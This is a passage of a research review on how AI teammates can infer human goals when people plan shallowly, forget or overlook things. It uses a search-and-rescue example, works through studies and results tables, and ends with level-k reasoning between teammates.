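| Chess, grouped by player's rating | Positions examined | 43.77 | 44.17 |
| Chess, grouped by opponent's rating | Positions examined | 43.84 | 44.17 |
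| Chess, grouped by time allowed | Positions examined | 43.61 | 44.15 |

In the mazes and the colour game, the alternative is a noise model. The chess comparison uses a stronger alternative model, which adjusts how much players trust their first instinct over the results of their search.

Only the mazes show a large gain. The researchers simulated five agents that searched between 1 and 20 steps ahead in the same way the budget model assumes. The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the noise model did not clearly distinguish the agents. This shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. The alternative was also weak, since an agent has four possible moves and a blind guess would be right about a quarter of the time.

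The colour game data came from 46,994 rounds between human players. A speaker and a listener see the same three colours, and the speaker describes one so that the listener can pick it. A speaker who considers only the literal meaning of words might call a purple patch "purple". If another patch also looks purple, a speaker who realises the listener could confuse the two might say "blue" instead. The listener can then reason about why the speaker avoided the obvious word.

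The budget counts these rounds of reasoning, so one parameter measures both how much a person thinks and how many times she nests one mind inside another. With a budget of zero, the speaker ignores the listener's mind, and with a budget of one, she models a listener who takes words literally. Using one parameter for both suits this game, in which thinking harder mostly means thinking about the partner. But when a speaker uses the obvious word in a hard turn, the model can only assign her a low budget, although she may have thought carefully about her partner and decided that the word would work.

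A teammate can also do one of the two kinds of thinking without doing much of the other. The rescuer who leaves the right-hand rubble to the robot has thought about her partner, but she may have planned her own route only a few metres ahead. To represent both, a designer would need one limit on how much she reasons about her partner and another on how far ahead she plans.

The estimated budgets make sense. Jacob and colleagues divided pairs of players into six groups by how often they won. The weakest group matched a model of a purely literal speaker, and stronger groups matched a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who thought about the listener. They also grouped rounds by difficulty, and speakers seemed to reason about the listener only in the hardest ones. In chess, the estimated number of positions a player examined rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time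 allowed for the game.

Yet knowing the budget hardly improved predictions of what people did. Predicting the listener's choice instead of the speaker's target gave equally mixed results, at 83.1% against 82.3% when grouped by skill and 82.1% against 82.7% when grouped by difficulty. In chess, the gain when grouped by the player's rating was about 48 more correct predictions out of 12,040 test moves. The likely reason is that other parts of the models had already learned from human behaviour, which left little for a budget to explain. The chess network, trained on almost six million human moves, got 42.06% right without search, so it must have learned many of the moves that short-sighted players make. The literal listener in the colour game sees all three colours and can learn how context changes the use of words, and it reaches 83.3% on its own.

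### How far ahead people plan

People have no single planning depth that a designer could look up. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 238 people the rules of unfamiliar board games, drawn from a set of 121, and asked how likely each player was to win. A simulated player that looks only one move ahead explained 81% of the variation in people's average judgements, about as much as any model could given how inconsistent the judgements were. A simulated player that searches about five moves deep explained 65%.

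These people had never played the games, and people look further ahead with practice. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) cites an estimate by van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) that human players of one board game search four to six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and that the number rises with expertise. An AI agent that learned its model of human behavior from experienced rescuers would probably expect too much foresight from a new rescuer.

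How far ahead people plan may also change from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted models to people who crossed a simulated road or overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one set of preferences and several planners. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps, then adds a learned estimate of the value of everything beyond them. The method also learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. The table shows how often each model's top prediction matched what people did in episodes held out of training.

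| Model | Crossing the road (52 people) | Overtaking (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans over the whole episode | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, the same throughout an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no preferences or planning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

This is better evidence for limited planning than the chess and colour results, because the gain over unlimited planning is nine or ten percentage points on real human behaviour. The third and fourth models have the same number of parameters and differ only in whether the mixture can change within an episode, so letting it change accounts for the three or four points between them. The method inferred preferences similar to those of the unlimited planner, which suggests that the limit improved the account of how people act more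 than it changed the account of what they want. But a model that simply copied people's actions predicted them even better.

The estimated planning depths are uncertain. People crossing the road seemed to plan less far ahead when they were near a car, but drivers seemed to plan further ahead when they were near the car in front. When the researchers retrained the highway model, the size of each driver's shift was only weakly reproducible. Kim and colleagues call the depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting the same person under time pressure. Until someone runs that test, part of what the model attributes to depth could be something else that varies with the situation, such as caution.

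### Forgetting

A rescuer who has forgotten a radio message may plan well but with a wrong idea of where the casualty is. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people like her as reasoning correctly from faulty memories. In this model, memory affects choices by changing what the person believes about the world, whereas in instance-based learning, people choose by recalling how similar choices turned out.

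The simulated person keeps a record of everything she has seen and done, but some entries may change at every step. She forms beliefs and chooses actions much as the student in the food-truck model does, except that she uses this changed record. Her beliefs can therefore become wrong even when she sees nothing new.

The test task is a T-shaped maze. The person looks at an object in a room at the bottom, then walks along a hallway and turns towards the arm that contains a matching object. At each step, each sighting of the object has a probability θ of disappearing from her memory. If θ is 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps. With three sightings, the chance that at least one lasts that long is 52%, so looking more than once makes her more likely to remember the object.

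Simulated people with imperfect memory learn to look at the object more than once. Someone with perfect memory glances at it and leaves. At θ = 0.4 the person looks several times, and at 0.7 she sometimes walks back to check before she turns. At 1.0 she picks an arm at random without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might mistake the walk back for a change of goal.

In all these cases the person behaves as though she knows how forgetful she is, because the researchers trained a separate set of choices for each value of θ. A real rescuer might overestimate her memory and never go back to check. The general model also allows memories to be lost or altered, but the test only covers loss. It therefore leaves out the rescuer who walks confidently to the wrong wing, since only a person with a false memory would do that.

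To infer θ, the observer needs a correct model of the environment, the person's goal, and the form that forgetting takes. It also needs the trained choices for each candidate value. It then uses a *nested particle filter*, which keeps a set of guesses about θ and, for each of them, a set of guesses about what the person currently remembers. After each action, the observer:

1. applies the right amount of forgetting to every guessed memory;
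2. works out what someone with that memory would believe;
3. checks how likely that belief makes the action, and reweights the guesses accordingly.

The output is an estimate of how forgetful the person is and what she believes now. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of corrupted memories, and the number of sequences quickly becomes unmanageable.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated people rather than real users. They used eleven values of θ and observed each simulated person for 100 steps. The average error fell by 90% within 45 steps, and the final error was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example with a true value of 0.4, the observer could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 for some time, because people with either value often act the same way. These results are very good, but the simulated people used exactly the memory model that the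 observer assumed, and the true value was always one of its eleven candidates.

The researchers also trained an assistant that could remind the person of what she had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell her what to do. It rarely interrupted people with good memories (θ up to 0.3) and reminded moderately forgetful people, usually just before they had to turn. For the most forgetful (θ of 0.9 and above), it relied more on direct instructions, because they would soon forget a reminder. If a robot knew that a rescuer was this forgetful, it should say "turn right" at the junction instead of repeating where the casualty is. However, most of the learning took two or three complete trips through the maze, and a rescuer may make the trip only once.

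An assistant's suggestions also take effort to understand. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who becomes less likely to accept a proposal the further it departs from the current state of the work:

P(accept) = σ(κ × (gain − ρ × g(distance)))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, g converts distance into difficulty, κ measures how decisively the user responds, and ρ measures how much the difficulty deters her. To learn ρ, an assistant should sometimes make a proposal that she will probably reject. In the paper's example, the gain equals the distance, the difficulty is the distance squared, κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The user then accepts half of the proposals at distance 2, but the most informative proposals are at a distance of about 3, where she accepts only 17%. These tests also used only simulated users. During a rescue, a suggestion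 made mainly to learn about the rescuer would take time that she may not have.

### Overlooking things

A rescuer may fail to notice a sign on the stairwell, rather than notice it and later forget it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer from people's actions what they tend to overlook. They build on the theory of *value-guided construal* (Ho and colleagues, 2022), in which people plan with a simplified picture of the scene, a construal, that contains only some of its objects. A good construal includes few objects but still leads to good results in the real world. A driver who wants to overtake should attend to the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked at the roadside.

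Banerjee and colleagues add habits of attention to this. A weight λ for each type of object makes a person more or less likely to include it, whatever its importance. Someone who learned to drive in southern California might have a negative weight for ice. The probability of a whole series of actions is then:

P(actions | λ) = Σ_C P(C | λ) × Π_t P(a_t | s_t, C)

C is a construal, and the product runs over all the actions in one trip. Like the equation for inference budgets, this one sums over a hidden variable, but the budget model draws a new budget for every action, while this model draws one construal for the whole trip. One overlooked object can therefore explain a series of related mistakes, which the noise model would count separately.

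The method takes recorded trips, a list of the objects, a way to plan with any subset of them, and knowledge of what the person wants. It then finds the set of weights that makes the recorded actions most likely. In a simple driving game with 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but did worse for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is ten times that for hitting a cone, so even drivers with a habit of ignoring parked cars usually attended to them, and their behaviour showed little trace of the habit.

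The researchers also checked whether an unusual goal could account for the same behaviour. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tends to ignore ice, then fitted a model of a driver who notices everything but may enjoy driving on ice. They also fitted the model's noise and how much weight the driver gave to the future. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The researchers chose this one scenario to show that such failures can happen, so it doesn't show how common they are.

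A larger test used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a driverless-car company. The other cars followed their recorded paths, while a trained program drove the car whose attention the method had to infer. The method recovered the attention weights of 215 simulated drivers from about twelve minutes of driving each. A scene with fifteen other vehicles has 32,768 possible construals, so the researchers allowed only the fifteen that contain a single vehicle. Nobody has yet shown that the method can recover the habits of a human driver. The method also assumes that the driver's goals are known and that attention stays fixed for the whole trip.

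The assumption of fixed attention looks doubtful. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out a paradox in choosing a construal before planning. A person would have to plan with all the objects to find out exactly which ones matter, so simplifying would save no effort. The researchers instead propose that people imagine moving along a route, look for obstacles just ahead, add these to their picture of the scene, and gradually forget the ones they have passed.

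Chen and colleagues compared the two theories on data that Ho and colleagues had collected. People planned routes through mazes in which most obstacles stayed hidden until they moved the mouse over them. In two experiments, the just-in-time model's predictions of which obstacles people would uncover had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with what people did, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. The two theories predicted which obstacles people remembered almost equally well (0.95 and 0.93).

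If people do add objects only as they need them, an AI teammate can't work out what the rescuer has noticed from the importance of the objects alone. The sign on the stairwell may matter more than anything else on the floor plan, but if she first thought of another route and it seemed good enough, she may never have looked at the sign. The robot would have to infer which route she considered first, as well as what she wants and how far ahead she planned.

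## Telling a false belief from an unusual goal or a planning limit

If an AI agent's model of its human teammate includes limits on planning and attention, the agent has more ways to explain each action, and the same evidence can support several of them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early model that inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from an agent's movements on a grid. Like the human judges they compared it with, the model attributed odd choices to false beliefs or strong temptations instead of random error. But a few actions were often consistent with several different sets of preferences.

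### Three explanations of one left turn

Suppose the AI agent considers only three of the earlier explanations for the rescuer's left turn: an unusual goal (treating the broken arm first), a false belief (that the bleeding casualty is on the left), and a short plan (one that stops before the locked stairwell).

Before she turns, the agent gives these explanations probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. She would turn left 88% of the time (the noisy-rationality figure from the earlier junction) if she had the unusual goal or the false belief, and 80% of the time if she had the short plan. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities become 21%, 31% and 48% after she turns left, so the agent has learned almost nothing about why she turned.

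She then passes a chalked notice from another crew saying that the bleeding casualty is in the right wing and the stairwell is locked. She keeps going left. If she wants to treat the broken arm, the notice gives her no reason to change course, so the likelihood of her going left is still 88%. If she had the bleeding casualty's location wrong, the notice has corrected her, and she would continue left only by a slip (12%). If she had not thought about the stairwell, she might still fail to work out what the notice means for her route (20%).

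| Explanation | Before the turn | After the turn | After she passes the notice | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to treat the broken arm first | 20% | 21% | 58% | Clear the rubble on the right for afterwards |
| She thinks the bleeding casualty is on the left | 30% | 31% | 12% | Tell her the right location |
| She hasn't planned as far as the stairwell | 50% | 48% | 30% | Warn her that it is locked |

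The second observation is more useful because the explanations make different predictions about it. Even so, 58% is well below the 75% the agent needs when the harm from a wrong reading is three times the benefit from a right one.

The result also depends on whether she read the notice. If there is an even chance that she missed it, the likelihoods become 0.88, 0.50 and 0.50, and the probabilities are 32%, 27% and 41%. The short plan is then the most likely explanation again.

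Sometimes the robot can help without knowing which explanation is true. One radio message giving the location and state of the stairwell would help under two of the three explanations, which together had a probability of 79% after the turn. The true explanation still matters later, because one message can permanently correct a false belief, but someone who plans only a few metres ahead is likely to make a similar mistake at the next junction, and someone who puts minor injuries first will probably do so again.

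### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The notice helped because the AI agent already had a short list of explanations and a definite idea of what she would do under each. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can supply those assumptions. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which says how much she wants each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that comes between wanting and acting, such as false beliefs, forgetting and short-sightedness. The argument runs as follows:

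1. Assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Watching her for longer can't add anything.
2. An explanation of her behaviour is any pair of a planner and a reward function that together produce this policy.
3. For every reward function, some planner completes such a pair. One that ignores the reward function and always outputs her actual policy will do. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all.
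4. The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair.
5. Anyone who has a valid pair can get the policy from it by running the planner on the reward function. No valid pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
6. Three absurd pairs are almost as simple as that, because each takes only a few more lines of code once the policy is there. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. In another, all she wants at any moment is to do exactly what she is doing. In the last, she hates everything she does and always picks the action she hates most.
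7. Every sensible pair also has a mirror image of about the same length, with the rewards reversed and a planner that pursues the worst outcome instead of the best.

By the last step, a rescuer who wants to save people but occasionally makes mistakes behaves exactly like one who wants them to die but is nearly always wrong about how to cause it. We can't tell the two apart by preferring the simpler explanation.

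Steps 5 to 7 are proofs, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how serious each one is, and people disagree about this across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements. The mirror image is still a problem even if the conjecture is wrong.

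They also give an example in which two opposite goals, each paired with a different belief, explain the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been playing as though he has it. She calls his bet. If she wants the money and judges by the cards, calling makes sense because she thinks she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges by his confidence, calling makes sense because she thinks she will probably lose. Anyone who knew Alice could find out which goal she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this already relies on many assumptions about what people are like.

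An agent that only has to predict can ignore this ambiguity, since all the valid pairs predict the same actions. The ambiguity matters when the agent acts on the goals it has inferred, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. These assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, people might assume that a rescuer who knows somebody is dying usually wants to help. Inverse planning has such assumptions built in, since the designer lists the possible goals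 and chooses a planner that mostly gets things right. In the rescue example, they are the priors and likelihoods. The theorem is therefore no reason to give up on inferring goals, but it does mean that the designer is responsible for part of the answer.

Another approach is to watch people when their goals are known. In a training drill, an instructor can tell the rescuer which casualty to treat and where to find them. If she still heads for the locked stairwell, an unusual goal and a false belief are both unlikely, so the AI agent learns something about her planning that it can use later, when it doesn't know her goal. This works only if she plans the same way in the drill as in a real emergency.

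Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, and went further by learning the planner from data instead of choosing one. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map with rewards on it and outputs the probability of each move. They trained it on demonstrations with known rewards. Then they froze the network and, for a new map, adjusted the rewards until the network's output matched the demonstrator's moves. A second version uses no known rewards. It starts with a network trained to imitate perfect planners, then adjusts the network and the rewards together, assuming that people are not far from perfect.

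The tests used twelve types of simulated demonstrator. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. Each type was tested with and without random noise. The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted the moves of a perfect, noise-free demonstrator after the walls had moved.

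| What the method assumes about planning | Average score | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| It is perfect | 67.0% | 61% |
| It is noisily rational | 79.7% | 60% |
| It is the same as in tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62% |
| It is close to perfect | about 85% | about 63% |
| Nothing about how good it is | 2.6% | 72% |

The bottom row shows the impossibility argument in practice. With no assumption about how well the demonstrator plans, the method predicted the most moves but recovered almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. The score was 2.6% for each of the twelve types, which suggests that the inferred rewards were unrelated to the demonstrators' goals. An AI teammate may therefore predict a person's actions well without learning anything about the person's goals.

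The two middle methods show that fairly weak assumptions can be enough. But Shah and colleagues are pessimistic about learning planners, because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, inference with an exact algorithm scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Their full results favour learning more than this comparison does. The exact algorithm did better for all six types of noise-free demonstrator, including the biased ones, but it scored under 9% for two of the noisy types and averaged only 71.9%. Since people are noisy, the average is probably the better guide.

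The networks date from 2019, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller now. The amount of data required is a more lasting problem. The method learned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, while a rescue team might manage a few dozen drills. Each demonstration also specified what the demonstrator would do in every square of the map.

### What a wrong assumption costs

Designers who have to assume something about how people plan need to know how much harm a wrong assumption can do. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student was too optimistic. An AI system that assumed the student had a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

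The main studies of this question are from 2021 and 2022, and most of their results come from simulated people. Simulated people are useful here because researchers need to know someone's true goals to check an inference about those goals. With real people, they could learn the true goals only by making the same kind of assumptions that the inference depends on.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a person's limits can make their goals easier to infer, as long as the observer knows what the limits are. In one test, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic, and the observer had to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the observer typically gave the true preferences a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess (a log loss of 1.383). Among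 drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed swerved off the road to overtake, while the others merged, and the observer typically gave the true preferences a probability of about 50% (a log loss of 0.690).

The same thing could happen in the damaged building. Suppose the quickest way to either casualty starts down the left corridor. A rescuer who plans perfectly turns left whichever casualty she wants to reach, so an observer can't infer her goal from the turn. If she looks only a few metres ahead, she sets off towards the casualty she wants to reach, and the observer can tell which one it is.

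The benefit disappears if the observer assumes the wrong kind of limit. In Chan and colleagues' study, an observer that treated systematically biased people as noisily rational could do worse than one that made no inference and kept its priors. Their example is a short-sighted person who goes to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. An observer that treats her as noisily rational assumes she saw both, and concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more to her.

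But in many of the tests, an observer who assumed the right kind of limit but the wrong amount still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming a roughly similar kind of limit helped, such as assuming that a person gives distant rewards less weight when she actually ignores everything beyond a certain number of steps. This is encouraging for limited-capacity models, since nobody is likely to know a rescuer's exact planning depth, and assuming a depth of five when the truth is three may well be good enough.

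Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case, a small error in the human model causes a large error in the inferred goal. Their proof applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose goals the model infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

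The proof constructs a person who matches the model except in tiny regions around the exact actions the observer saw, where she is far more likely to act than the model predicts. Real biases are rarely like this. A driver with such a bias would strongly prefer turning the wheel to 31.4159 degrees, but have no special preference for the angles on either side.

Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result:

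expected squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person

The divergence measures how different the predicted and true action probabilities are, averaged over the situations the person meets. If it is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the expected squared error.

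This guarantee has two conditions. The first is that a single goal fits the data best, so the result doesn't cover the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The second is *strong log-concavity*, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, once an action has become less likely as a goal gains importance, it must not become more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when the goal's value is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The rescuer could be another exception. If the bleeding casualty matters little to her, she goes left to the casualty with the broken arm. If the bleeding casualty matters more, she goes right and climbs over the rubble. If he matters more than her own safety, she might go left again to take a faster but dangerous way round. Her left turn would then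 fit both very low and very high concern for him, and a small error in the model could switch the inference from one to the other.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence with a formula that depends on how steeply the person and the model discount future rewards. With five possible actions, a maximum reward of 3, a model that discounts by 2% per step and a person who discounts by 10%, the formula gives a bound of 1,200, which is several times the largest divergence possible in such a task.

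The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In three small mazes and a game about landing a spacecraft, the error in the inferred goal shrank steadily as the model came closer to the simulated person. Ten people also played the landing game, and most of them misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Again, a model closer to human play gave a better estimate of where the player was trying to land. However, the "human" in this test was a program trained to imitate the ten players together, and the goal was a single number. The test didn't compare a person who has an unusual goal with one who has a false belief.

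### Making the explanations come apart

A designer can rely less on assumptions by choosing which task the person faces. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, select the task likely to reveal the most about someone's limits. For each candidate task, they simulate people with different limits, work out what an observer would infer from their behaviour, and average how far the observer's probabilities move from the priors. They call this average the *expected information gain*.

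The tasks are branching trees with a hidden reward or penalty at each point. The simulated person pays to uncover some of them and then picks a path. The observer must work out whether she plans one, two or three steps ahead. In a tree two levels deep, all three planners behave almost identically, and the observer is right 33% of the time, which is chance. Accuracy rises to 60% with three levels and 72% with six. A short, simple drill could therefore be useless for measuring how far ahead a rescuer plans, no matter how many times she repeats it.

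Dubey and colleagues conclude that no single task is best for every purpose. Deeper trees usually reveal more in total, while shallower ones reveal more for each item the person uncovers. They also report that with the smallest tree, the observer perfectly identified people with the shortest plans and the smaller memory, and they take this as a sign that small tasks suit simple strategies. That is probably a mistake, because an observer that always guessed this type would get the same result. In the same tree, the observer's probabilities barely moved from the priors, and it was right about one time in six overall, with six types to choose from.

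The method measures limits but does not infer goals, so it would suit drills in which the goal is known. An instructor could choose a floor plan on which rescuers who plan only a few steps ahead soon take a different route from those who plan further. The instructor could then estimate a rescuer's planning depth from the route taken and give that estimate to the AI agent, which would have less to infer during a real rescue.

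In a real rescue nobody can choose the building, but a robot can influence which decisions its teammate has to make. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have the robot steer the person towards *critical decision points*, where people with different goals would do different things next. They score each situation s by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

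M(s) = Σ_{i<j} D(π_i(s), π_j(s))

π_i(s) is the set of probabilities for the next action of someone with goal i, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. In a corridor with no exits, M is zero because everyone walks on. At the junction, people with one goal turn left 88% of the time and people with the other do so 12% of the time, so M is 0.76 if D is the total variation distance.

In a cooking test of this method, a robot and a person take turns, and only the person knows which of 30 meals they are making. The robot looks a few moves ahead and prefers actions that are useful for many meals and leave the step that reveals the meal to the person. If the meal could be a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the remaining ingredients and waits to see whether the person puts the kale in the bowl or the pan. In simulation, meals that needed 18.7 steps on average took 0.70 extra steps with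 this method. They took 7.02 extra steps with a robot that chose whatever would change its own beliefs the most, and 11.0 with one that inferred the goal without trying to influence the person.

These differences are large, but the simulated person always followed one of the 30 recipes correctly and never changed her mind. The trials with a physical robot covered two meals, and one of the researchers played the human. Ghose and colleagues also give the robot a list of possible goals and examples of how people pursue each one, but neither accounts for false beliefs. At the junction, a rescuer who wants to reach the casualty with the broken arm and one who has mixed up the casualties both turn left 88% of the time. The robot therefore can't use the turn to tell an unusual goal from a false belief, even though the junction is a critical decision point for telling two goals apart.

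To tell these explanations apart, the robot needs to change what the rescuer knows, and it can do this with a radio message that also helps her. Suppose that straight after the left turn, the robot tells her only where the bleeding casualty is. If she turns back, the probability of a false belief rises from 31% to 70%. If she keeps going, it falls to 6%, the probability of a short plan rises to 63%, and the robot should warn her about the stairwell next. Telling her about the casualty and the stairwell together is probably better, because it saves time while someone is bleeding in the right wing, although if she then turned back, the robot would not know which fact she had been missing.

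## How many levels of reasoning about each other a team needs

If the rescuer turned left because she expects the robot to clear the rubble on the right, the robot has to predict what she expects it to do. People rarely take such reasoning beyond a step or two. This limit isn't always a weakness, because two teammates who each think one step further can do worse.

### Two rescuers and two rooms

Suppose two rescuers have to choose between two rooms. The near room holds three casualties and the far room holds two. Each rescuer has time to get everyone out of one room before the smoke becomes too thick. The rescuers can't talk to each other. If they split up, they save all five casualties. If they both go to the near room, they save three, and if they both go to the far room, they save two.

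*Level-k reasoning* is a theory of how people make such choices. A level-0 player picks at random. A player at any higher level k assumes that everyone else is at level k−1 and chooses the best reply. A level-1 rescuer therefore assumes her partner is equally likely to go to either room. Going to the near room would save four people on average and going to the far room 3.5, so she goes to the near room.

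| Level | What she assumes about her partner | Where she goes | Order of theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Either room, at random | – |
| 1 | Picks at random | Near | Zero |
| 2 | Is at level 1, so goes near | Far | One |
| 3 | Is at level 2, so goes far | Near | Two |

The last column is there because levels and orders differ by one. A level-1 rescuer chooses sensibly without considering her partner's mind, so her reasoning is order zero.

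A level-1 and a level-2 rescuer together save all five people. Two level-1 rescuers both go to the near room and save three. Two level-2 rescuers each leave the near room to the other, so both go to the far room and save only two. Two people who chose rooms by coin toss would do better, saving 3.75 on average. Reasoning much deeper than one's partner doesn't help either, since a level-3 rescuer goes to the same room as a level-1 rescuer. A robot working with a level-1 rescuer should therefore reason at level 2 and no deeper.

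Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, propose a more realistic version. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, a player at level k thinks that other people are a mixture of all the levels below k. She has the proportions among those levels right, but she doesn't realise that anyone thinks as far as she does. The share of people at each level follows a Poisson distribution:

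f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps of reasoning people take. If τ is 1.5, 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% at higher levels.

A level-2 rescuer now allows for some random partners as well as level-1 ones. She gives an 80% chance that her partner will go to the near room, so she still goes to the far one. A level-3 rescuer puts that chance at only 55%, because some of the partners she imagines are at level 2, so she slightly prefers the near room (3.9 people saved against 3.7). From level 5 upwards, everyone goes to the near room. This illustrates a general result in the paper that neighbouring levels come to hold the same beliefs and make the same choices as the levels rise, so adding more levels eventually gains nothing. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) found similar diminishing returns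 in simulated competitive games, where first- and second-order agents clearly beat simpler opponents but a third order added little.

There is some direct evidence that people expect others to reason at a mixture of levels. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017), some people played games and others predicted what the players would do. The predictors often expected a few naive players, along with others who would play the best reply to them.

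Knowing the average depth of reasoning helps an AI teammate little in the two-room problem. When τ is 1.5, 59% of people go to the near room. A robot that could do a rescuer's job and knew only this would expect to save 3.82 people by going to the near room and 3.77 by going to the far one. If it knew whether this rescuer was at level 1 or level 2, it could save all five.

### How many steps people take

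Camerer and colleagues estimated τ from many games, including one in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player expects the others to pick at random and average 50, so picks 33. A player who reasoned all the way through, and expected everyone else to do the same, would pick 0. Real groups typically average between 20 and 35. Across 24 groups playing games of this type, the estimates of τ had a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1.3.

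The estimated depth of reasoning varied between groups, from close to zero for students at one community college to 3.7 for game theorists. It was 1.0 for company chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds and 2.8 for portfolio managers. In a version of the game where picking 72 was the winning strategy, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate. Depth therefore seems to depend on training and the stakes, as well as on the person. Even in a group of fifty or more, the margin of error spans about one step, the difference between going to the near room and going to the far one.

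The researchers also fitted the model to 60 games of other kinds, and the median estimate of τ was 1.55. The games closest to the two-room problem had some of the lowest estimates. In these games, twelve people decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only some of them, and τ was about 0.7. Yet the number who entered closely tracked the number of places. Camerer and colleagues explain that in their model, people at higher levels act as though they had moved later and seen what the others did, so they fill the gaps the others leave.

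This works in a crowd because its members reason at several different levels, but a pair is too small to rely on that mix. Two people drawn at random from a population with τ = 1.5 would choose the same room 52% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected if each tossed a coin.

In some team tasks, reasoning beyond level 1 makes no difference. Suppose a heavy beam traps a casualty and the rescuers can lift it only if they all help, so anyone who goes to the beam while a teammate stays away achieves nothing. Each rescuer could instead treat a minor injury, which is worth 0.4 of a freed casualty. With two rescuers, a level-1 player assumes a 50% chance that the other will come, so she goes to the beam. With three, she assumes only a 25% chance that both others will come, so she treats the minor injury. Players at all higher levels make the same choices. Camerer and colleagues use a game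 with this structure to explain why larger groups more often settle for the safe but worse outcome. If one of the three is a robot that announces it is on its way to the beam, each of the other two is again unsure about only one partner and should go.

### Knowing what someone can see, and using it

These games measure how people reason about strangers when they have time to think. In a joint task, people have to consider a teammate's point of view while they are busy, and they can fail to do so even when they know what the other person can see.

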